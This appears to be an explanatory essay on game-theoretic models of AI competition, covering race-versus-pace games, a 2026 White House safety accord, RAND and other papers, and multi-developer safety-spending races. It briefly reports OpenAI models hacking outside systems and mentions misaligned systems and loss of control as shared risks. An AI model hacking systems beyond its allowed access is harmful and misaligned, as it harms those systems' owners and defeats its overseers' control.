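# Modelling strategic interaction among many parties in AI competition and governance

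## The situation to be modelled and the limits of two-player games

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Part of it developed alongside nuclear weapons, and political scientists have used it to study arms races ever since. Over the past decade, a smaller group of researchers has applied it to advanced AI, where companies and governments choose how fast to build more capable systems, how much to spend on safety, what to reveal and which agreements to join. A company that delays a model by another month for testing loses little if its rivals also delay, but may lose its market if they don't.

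Most public argument about AI competition relies on the smallest model that can express the problem, a two-by-two game in which two players each choose once between two actions. Although the game is easy to draw, people can easily misuse it. Those who agree on the game still reach opposite conclusions from it, and the real situation has many more than two players.

### The accord of September 2026

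One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Five of the six companies are developers, meaning companies or states that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that the others use to train their systems.

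*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up. First, internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

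The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it and has no enforcement mechanism, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but the accord contains no sanction for it to apply. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go.

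Two weeks earlier, on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which the best models improve, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explains why they spoke of pacing rather than a pause. Many in the industry believe that somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so the most they hope for is enough delay to get safeguards right. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a financial incentive not to slow down, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the calls. On the day of the signing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was already pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not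 training a model at all.

Several other parties are involved besides the signatories. The US government could regulate AI developers but is also a contestant. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump described the race with China as one with a winner, a loser and no second place, a week after the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and Washington and Beijing each regard the other as the obstacle to a global approach, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chip makers gain when everybody races. There are also the middle powers, states that have no leading developer of their own but do have capital, researchers, sites for data centres or a place in the chip supply chain.

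### The basic concepts

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about, such as profit, security and survival. Where chance plays a part, the analyst calculates the expected payoff by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might face. If the players each choose once, at the same time, a strategy is just an action.

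One action dominates another if it gives the player a better outcome whatever the other players do. It dominates weakly if the outcome is never worse and sometimes better. A player with a dominant action doesn't need to predict what the others will do. When players do need to predict each other, the standard tool is the Nash equilibrium. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, defines this as a choice of strategy by each player such that nobody gains by deviating alone. A game may have several equilibria, and the players can get stuck in one that is good for none of them.

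In a repeated game, the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what the others did before. If everyone knows which round is the last, players will defect in that round because no one can retaliate afterwards. Since cooperating in the round before can't prevent this, they will defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is no known last round, the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation, provided the players care enough about the future.

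Private information is something that one player knows and the others do not. For example, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on the afternoon of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Until then, a rival had to judge OpenAI's caution without knowing this.

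### One set of numbers, three games

Suppose two sides, either companies or governments, each choose whether to race or pace. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding back capability growth so that safety can keep up. Finishing first earns a prize worth 100. If both sides pace, they split the prize. If only one races, it takes the whole prize, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning it. Racing also risks disaster, with probability 0.15 if one side races and 0.20 if both do. In a disaster, each side loses L, whoever caused it. The numbers are invented, but the structure is close to what most writers on the subject have in mind.

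A side that races against a pacing rival can expect 100 − 0.15L. The pacing rival gets no prize and bears the same risk, so it can expect −0.15L. If both race, each can expect 50 − 0.20L, and if both pace, each gets 50. Each side's best choice now depends on the size of L.

| One side's expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 400 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the other paces | 85 | 40 | −50 |
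| It paces, the other races | −15 | −60 | −150 |
| Both race | 30 | −30 | −150 |

With L at 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a higher payoff than pacing whether the rival paces (85 against 50) or races (30 against −15), so racing is dominant. Both sides race and get 30 each, though both would prefer the 50 each would get if both paced.

When L is 400, racing is no longer dominant. Each side now does better to pace if its rival paces (50 against 40), but still does better to race if its rival races (−30 against −60). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both sides pace and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first.

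When L is 1,000, pacing weakly dominates racing, because it scores 100 points more against a pacing rival and the same against a racing one. When L is above 1,000, the dominance is strict. A side should then pace even if the other races, because the added danger of racing too would outweigh its half-chance at the prize.

The boundaries follow from the same expressions. Racing against a pacing rival is the better choice when 100 − 0.15L exceeds 50, which means L is below about 333. Racing against a racing rival is the better choice when L is below 1,000. Between these two values the game is a stag hunt, and each side's best choice depends on how confident it is that the other will pace. If a side thinks the other will pace with probability q, pacing is better when q exceeds 500/L − 0.5. The required confidence is 75 per cent at L = 400 and 33 per cent at L = 600. Greater fear of disaster therefore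 reduces the trust needed for pacing, but when L is just above the lower boundary, a side must be nearly certain that its rival will pace.

A fourth game appears if the danger comes mostly from competition itself. If L stays at 400 and the risk from two racers stays at 0.20, but the risk from a lone racer falls to 0.02, then a lone racer expects 92, a lone pacer −8, and two racers −30 each. Each side wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this game chicken, and the side that first convinces the other it will not stop gets the higher payoff.

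### Which game is the AI race?

Connor Martin writes that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That description fits a stag hunt better. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, assurance does not help, because a company would race even if it knew its rival would pace. If the leaders who called for a joint slowdown meant that they would keep to one once they could trust the others, then by their own account they are in the stag hunt (L = 400), not the prisoner's dilemma (L = 100).

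The most careful two-player treatment is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), taken to be AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military relevance. One country gets there first and receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the countries face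 a coordination problem. Despite the paper's title, the model alone does not determine which case holds.

The RAND model rules out dominant restraint because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country cannot reduce the harm by holding back, so it has no reason to. In the worked example, a second racer adds five percentage points of risk, and that alone makes pacing dominant at high L. Abraham and colleagues list added risk from a second racer among the extensions that would alter their game. How much risk the second racer adds is an empirical question that deserves more attention than it gets.

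They also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive, and with commercial returns in the meantime. If countries can punish a defector by accelerating in every later round, restraint is stable when p is close to one and the interim returns from joint restraint exceed those from joint acceleration. Cooperation is hardest to sustain near the end, when AGI is likely to arrive in any given round and the stakes are highest. Countries then expect fewer later rounds in which to punish a defector, so the condition for restraint moves back towards the one-shot comparison of gain and cost.

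RAND's other model has bleaker results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repetition, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or misaligned systems. Repetition helps under some conditions in one RAND model and hurts in the other. In both, fear of a common disaster could make restraint possible.

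*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this fear is already enough. In its model, nobody gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, there is a probability p of doom, which has a negative value D for everyone; otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses as much. Building against a rival who abstains is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W + pD is above zero, that is, if p is below W/(W + |D|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends at p = 10 per cent; if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent. The algebra is right, and it refutes the common claim that a treaty makes sense only for people who think doom more likely than not. But a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing in time to save their own life, or who regards a rival's victory as a kind of doom, may put the ratio below nine.

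Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*, that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each of the two states. In the worked example, this is true without qualification only when L is 1,000 or more. In a stag hunt, it is true for a state that has good reason to think the other is holding back. That condition makes their companion piece, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), important to the case, because it argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. Wagman (2026) makes the condition explicit in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too,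 and that enforceable brakes can supply that confidence where trust is absent. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in *Fortune* (2026), also see a stag hunt, but in theirs the reward for cooperating is partly the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

Not everyone accepts that cooperation becomes easier as the danger grows. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, points out that overfishing and global warming become easier to cooperate on once the damage is visible and the parties have dealt with one another for years. With AGI, the damage may come too late for anyone to learn from it, and the essay concludes that the dilemma is permanent. This is an objection to relying on L, because governments may give little weight to a loss that nobody has seen, however large it is. Sarah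 Kreps goes further in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster development could enhance strategic stability. All the games above depend on the assumption that racing adds to the risk, which would need to be re-examined if she is right.

Most of this is a dispute about numbers, and the players may disagree about them too. Suppose one government believes that L is 100, the other believes it is 400, and each knows what the other believes. The less worried government races because racing is its dominant strategy. The more worried one expects this and races too, so a single unworried player is enough to eliminate the good equilibrium.

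How much the accord's lack of penalties matters also depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pace is worthless without penalties. In a stag hunt, companies in principle need only assurance that the others will pace too, and audits are a natural way to provide it. But under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so their findings reassure its directors but not its competitors.

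### What every two-by-two game leaves out

Adding players changes the answer even when nothing else changes. If six developers instead of two shared the prize of 100 by all pacing, each would get about 17. A lone racer would still expect 100 − 0.15L, which is 40 at L = 400. Joint pacing is therefore no longer an equilibrium at that loss, as it was for two sides; L would have to exceed about 556. The players also differ in kind. Nvidia does not compete for the same prize as Anthropic, and a middle power may be choosing between hosting data centres and joining a treaty, neither of which is racing or pacing.

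A two-by-two game also leaves out time. It doesn't represent who is ahead, the possibility of a warning shot, or the option to pace this year and race next year. Yet who is ahead affects what each side wants. Trump explained his reluctance to work with China by saying that the United States was leading, and asked why he would want to do anything. The payoffs behind that remark differ between the two countries, and they would change if China drew level.

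Real players also have incomplete information, whereas in the table both sides can see every number, including the other's. A developer knows its own test results and safety record far better than its rivals do, and has reasons to exaggerate some of them and hide others. Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information as a gap in their own model, along with asymmetric payoffs, sequential moves, and the number of players.

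The players in a two-by-two game also cannot make agreements, because they can only pick a row or a column. They cannot sign, inspect, pay, punish or walk out. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. That threat would change the payoffs, but it is not one of the moves in the game. The game also leaves out the details of an agreement. According to The News International, the congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the accord's independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency and not to company leaders. Whom the auditors report to could decide whether rivals believe the audits, but a choice between two actions cannot represent it.

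Finally, OpenAI and the United States each contain people with different preferences. The OpenAI staff who raised safety warnings, the executives who set them aside and the investors awaiting a share sale rank the outcomes differently. In Washington, the president signed a safety accord on the same day that he promised never to stifle the technology. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start". A modeller who gives each organisation one payoff has to decide whose preferences it represents. With L at 100 for the investors and 400 for the safety staff, that decision alone changes which game the model describes.

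## Choosing the players, moves and payoffs

A modeller can avoid picking a game by accident by making the decisions in a fixed order, since each one narrows the options for the next. The modeller states the question, names the players, lists their moves, writes the payoffs, fixes who knows what and when, chooses the solution concept (the rule for deciding which outcomes count as predictions), and then removes whatever doesn't change the answer. Modellers who begin with the payoffs, as people do when they start from the prisoner's dilemma, have usually settled the conclusion before stating the question.

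### The question and the players

A usable question names an outcome that could go either way and something that might change it. "Will the White House accord slow its signatories down?" names both, unlike "Is AI an arms race?" A model that answers it must include speed among the moves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. The accord doesn't restrict that share or reduce what each company gains from speeding up, so in this model the race goes on as before. Asking whether the accord's audits would lead companies to choose more safety work requires a different model, because Gan fixes safety effort in advance.

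The players are the parties whose choices affect the outcome and who adjust those choices to what others do. The model can treat everyone else as part of the background. For example, a chip maker that sells to anyone at the market price can be modelled as a cost, and becomes a player only when it starts choosing its customers.

It is hard to decide whether to model a state as a single player. Doing so keeps the algebra short and suits questions about what two governments could agree to if each could keep its commitments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use two states because so few places have the necessary computing power and talent, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. That assumption is doubtful for the United States. In the role-playing exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of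 AI Race Dynamics* (2024), companies typically kept the final decision on deploying the most powerful systems, while the US government kept the hard power to protect them. This is only what the participants imagined would happen, but it is a reason to give the companies their own moves.

In the political scientist Robert Putnam's two-level game, governments bargain with each other at the international level. At the national level, groups press their government for the policies they want, and politicians build coalitions among them. A leader plays at both levels at once and needs a deal that will pass at both. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) begins with the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to free its oil prices. In each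 government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit allowed it to win. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam argues that neither foreign pressure nor domestic politics alone would have produced these policies, and that "the state" should be a plural noun.

The earlier stag hunt, with a disaster loss of 400, shows what the second level adds. A government that gets 50 if both sides pace and 40 if it races alone will pace if it trusts its rival to do the same. But suppose that holding its companies back lowers its payoff by 15 points because of lost investment and angry donors at home. Pacing is now worth 35, and the government races even if it is certain its rival will pace. If a treaty gives the president someone else to blame and reduces the domestic penalty to 5, pacing is worth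 45 and both sides pacing is an equilibrium again. A model with one player per state would miss both the failure and the treaty's effect. The second level requires an extra set of numbers that nobody can observe, so it is worth adding only when the factions rank the outcomes differently.

### The moves and the payoffs

Two moves are enough to model a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sign a treaty. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) gives each state one irreversible move, deploying AGI. Roussel and colleagues let states race or pause, because governments decide in coarse terms, but they expect a third option, more safety work without a halt, to be rational in a narrow range of cases. Speed and spending, however, are matters of degree. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from zero to full at every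 moment, so a firm can advance exactly as fast as safety does. The industry's leaders said in September that they wanted to do this, and a model with only "race" and "pause" cannot represent it.

In setting the payoffs, the modeller has to specify whom a disaster harms. The harm from a lawsuit or a failed product is private, because a developer that stays out of the race avoids it. The harm from losing control of a very capable system may be shared, so that a developer that stays out still suffers if a rival causes it. Many accidents would fall in between, harming everyone to some extent and the responsible company most.

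The modeller also has to specify the source of the danger. Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and accumulates with each unit of capability gained. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. Suppose a developer can cover the same stretch of capability in 18 months or in 36, at a steady pace. If the danger comes from having the systems, assume a hazard of 1 per cent a month. If it comes from advancing them, assume that the whole stretch carries the same total hazard as 18 of those months, however fast the developer covers it. The last two rows of the table add safety research that cuts the hazard by about 8 per cent a month, which is Gan's rate.

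| Chance of disaster | Taking 18 months | Taking 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from having, no safety progress | 16% | 30% |
| Danger from advancing, no safety progress | 16% | 16% |
| Danger from having, with safety progress | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| Danger from advancing, with safety progress | 8.7% | 5.4% |

Slowing down helps in only one of the four rows. But a constant state hazard is an extreme case. If the danger grows with capability, delay gives safety research time to advance before capability reaches dangerous levels. Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard depend on how far the leading firm is above a safety threshold that rises steadily. There is no risk at or below the threshold, but above it a pause leaves both firms exposed until the threshold reaches the leader's level.

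Simple models usually assume that restraint is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this assumption fails once any risky technology exists, because further development can also bring solutions and make society richer and more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how people use the extra time. In Gan's calibrated model, if nobody learns anything from safety research, racing companies would not slow down, and a rule binding all of them would not require it.

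The modeller also has to assign a value to second place. Tan sets it near zero, arguing that the first state with AGI would dominate the other militarily, politically and economically. That seems too low for companies. Gan gives every surviving company a value and adds a prize three times as large for the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit but never to zero, and both firms earn more if they advance together. It is much harder to say whether a state that came second would lose its sovereignty, and a modeller who assumes it would should give a reason.

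### Information, timing and the solution concept

For every number in the model, the modeller should write down who can see it and when. In August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A game in which every developer knows the release rules would accurately describe those companies, but not a start-up or a Chinese competitor.

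The order of moves can matter as much as the payoffs. If one side in the stag hunt chooses first and the other can see its choice, the first side paces and the second does best to follow, which removes the coordination problem. In chicken, the first mover races and the other gives way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order doesn't change the outcome. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) models regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits first and the other responds. Either the regulator or the companies can go first, and the paper matches one order to civilian uses of AI and the other to safety-critical and military uses.

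A Nash equilibrium is enough for a game in which everybody chooses once. For play over time, the usual requirement is subgame perfection, which admits only threats that a player would want to carry out when the time came. Fudenberg and Koh mostly use a narrower concept, Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current safety threshold. A firm can respond to a rival's lead but can't punish a rival for past conduct. This suits their question of whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, because any restraint must then come from the danger itself. Markov perfect equilibrium would be a poor choice for studying a treaty that relies on retaliation against cheats.

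The last step is to remove parts of the model and solve it again to see whether the results change. Tan describes the value of AGI as a random process with a growth rate and a volatility, but notes that neither appears in the paper's results. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the loser's payoff can also be removed, because the level of risk at which the game changes type doesn't depend on it. Root did the same test in reverse by adding features one at a time.

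### Two papers, two conclusions

Tan's paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues both model two self-interested states and a disaster that hits both. Tan concludes that the disaster cannot deter the states from racing, however large it is, while Roussel and colleagues conclude that a large enough disaster makes a moratorium rational.

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned, and its value V goes to the two states in shares of 1 − S for the leader and S for the follower. Otherwise each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

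- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. But leading has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. The range between these two thresholds is the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a loss.

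If π = 0.8, D = 400, I = 10 and S = 0, so that second place is worth nothing, the thresholds are 12.5 and 112.5. When V is 100, the leader expects a payoff of −10 and the follower −80, so each state races to lead even though the leader also expects a loss.

The paper's condition for the region to exist does not follow from its two thresholds. Rederiving it from them gives D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). When S is zero, any positive loss D is enough, so the region follows directly from the set-up. Tan also infers that a larger D only widens the region, and that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everybody, would not slow the race by itself.

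Roussel and colleagues give a safe win a payoff of 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C for both states, where C can be greater than 1. The winner causes a disaster with probability 0.15 if it raced and never if it paused. Racing also improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time when the states are evenly matched, the stakes are winner-takes-all (W = 1) and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they plot. Under these conditions, their formulas make racing dominant when C is below about 1.6 and pausing dominant when C is above about 8.9. In between, the game is a stag hunt.

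Unequal states can produce a fourth pattern, in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. This happens for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 if the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice.

| Assumption | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers a disaster | Both states | Both states |
| If both hold back | No payoff given | One state still wins, safely |
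| Effect of one state's restraint on the risk | None | Lowers it, as the cautious state may win |
| Worth of second place | About zero | From zero to as much as first |

Both papers include shared disaster, so it can't explain the difference. Most of the difference comes from the empty entry for joint restraint. Suppose that in Tan's game both states get zero if neither deploys, and that each is equally likely to lead if both deploy. With V at 100, a state then gets 0 if both wait, −10 if it deploys alone, −80 if it waits and the other deploys, and −45 if both deploy. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. The same is true throughout the suicide region, which is the range in which a state would wait if its rival waited but deploy if its rival deployed.

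A bigger disaster now favours restraint. At V = 150 and D = 400 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because deploying is the better choice even against a rival that waits. Raising D to 600 moves the upper threshold to 162.5 and turns the game into a stag hunt, so a warning shot could make restraint stable after all. Tan argues in defence that the race is already under way and that a state should take its rival's acceleration as given. That may be right, but it is an assumption about what states believe, and the result that the paper attributes to the algebra depends on it. Tan also accepts that a state would go back to weighing the disaster if monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

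The moratorium paper also has a generous payoff entry, because when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely and collects the full prize. A state that pauses alone still wins 18 per cent of the time, which cuts the total risk from 15 per cent to about 12. In an ordinary moratorium, nobody builds superintelligence. If a pausing state never wins and a joint pause brings no prize, then against a racing rival, pausing gives −0.15C and racing gives 0.425 − 0.15C. C cancels, as D did, so pausing is no longer dominant at any C. Against a pausing rival, racing gives 0.85 − 0.15C, so a joint pause is stable only when C is above about 5.7, instead of 1.6. A joint pause can still hold, but only if the disaster is more than three times as bad as the original model required and each state can trust its rival.

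Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing carries no risk. If it carried a 5 per cent risk, the lower boundary in their original model would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0, a small change by comparison.

Changing the value of second place moves the boundaries but does not reverse either result. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the moratorium paper's boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9. In Tan's model, giving the follower a quarter of the value moves the thresholds to 25 and 150. This widens the suicide region, because the leader's smaller share also makes deployment less profitable. With the numbers above, the region closes only when the follower's share reaches 47 per cent.

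The cancellation is fragile because it requires the disaster to be equally likely and equally bad whoever deploys. If the follower suffered only 90 per cent of the leader's loss, the lower threshold would rise from 12.5 to 22.5. If the follower escaped entirely, it would rise to 112.5 and there would be no suicide region. Private liability for the leader has a similar effect, because it also makes the leader lose more than the follower. Beliefs can also lower the threshold. If each state thinks that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, deploying its own seems to make a disaster less likely, and the threshold falls below zero. Each state would then deploy an AGI that was worth nothing, purely to stop the other from deploying. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with D.

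Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) They cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. But C measures that cost relative to the value of winning. If governments now fear AI more but also want it more, C may not have risen.

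### Signs of a badly specified model

The most common fault is a conclusion that rests on a single payoff entry. Modellers can find such an entry by changing the entries one at a time, across the range that informed people would defend, and checking which changes reverse the result. Debate should then focus on that entry. One example is the shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' model, which does not rise when a second party joins the race. In the comments under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author points to another in that model. If a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, pausing could be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks.

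Another bad sign is a player without a real choice. The states in Tan's model can lead or follow, but no combination of their moves preserves the status quo, so the model can't show whether they would have preferred it. A player whose best action is the same at every plausible parameter value also has no real choice, and the modeller might as well replace that player with a constant.

Extreme values expose other gaps. If S is one half in Tan's model and the AGI is perfectly safe, each state would rather follow, because it gets the same share without incurring I. The formula for the lower threshold then gives no value at which anybody would deploy. Tan says states would decide by whether deployment is worth its cost and risk. That is sensible, but it relies on a comparison with doing nothing, which was missing from the winner-take-all case.

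It also helps to let the players make a choice that the modeller has fixed, and see what they choose. In Gan's payoff, a company earns nothing from serving customers, so if it could choose its own safety effort, it would move all the computing power that serves them to safety, which no real company would do. Gan acknowledges this and fixes safety effort for that reason. Fixing it is acceptable for a question about speed but would ruin a model of how much companies spend on safety.

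## Races among many developers who trade safety for speed

In the simplest models of safety spending, each developer divides a fixed budget between speed and safety, and all developers choose once, at the same time. Spending more on speed makes a developer more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

### Contest functions

A model of a race needs a contest function, a formula that turns the players' efforts into their chances of winning the prize. In the most decisive version, the player who puts in the most effort always wins. In the ratio form, each player's chance equals its share of the total effort, so a developer that puts in twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. The modeller can adjust how much effort matters in the ratio form by first raising each player's effort to a power m. At m = 0 every player has the same chance, and as m grows,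 the developer that puts in the most effort comes to win almost always.

Gan uses the logit form, in which each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by the same factor. Only the gap in months matters, so the odds don't change if every company arrives a month earlier. An intermediate value of the factor describes a market where arriving first helps but customers can still switch to a later model.

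### Skill, caution and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race with a single winner. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

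The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. That point is decisive if teams' capabilities differ by at most half a point, but minor if they can differ by as much as ten.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

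Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and its AI is now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en) and a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

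Extra teams raise the risk because a team with many rivals seldom wins, and so seldom suffers from its own recklessness, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, their formulas give a risk of 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

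### A worked example with n firms

The ratio form gives a model that is easier to extend. Each of n firms has one unit of resources and puts x into speed and the rest into safety. It wins a prize worth 1 with probability equal to its share of total speed, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x.

Suppose that one firm chooses y while its n − 1 rivals all choose x. If a disaster destroys the prize but does no other harm, the firm's expected payoff is

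y(1 − y) / (y + (n − 1)x).

The best y is where the derivative is zero, which gives (1 − 2y)(y + (n − 1)x) = y(1 − y). In an equilibrium where all firms do the same, y = x, and this reduces to n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x. Hence

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The overall risk of disaster is x, the probability that the winner causes one. It is 33 per cent with two firms, 40 per cent with three and 44 per cent with five.

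Now let a disaster also cost every firm L times the prize, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is the average of the firms' risks, weighted by their chances of winning, so the payoff becomes

{y(1 − y) − L[y² + (n − 1)x²]} / (y + (n − 1)x).

Setting the derivative to zero and then y = x gives n(1 − 2x − 2Lx) = 1 − x − nLx, and so

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nL).

The enmity e in Armstrong and colleagues' model is another form of L. In the worked example, a firm's own success is worth 1, a rival's success 0 and a disaster −L. Rescaling these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and the firm's own success 1 gives e = 1/(1 + L). The teams' hostility and their fear of disaster are therefore one parameter, and the two models can be compared directly with μ set to 1.

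| Developers | Highest score wins, e = 1 | Ratio form, L = 0 | Highest score wins, e = 0.5 | Ratio form, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 44% | 60% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 80% | 31% |

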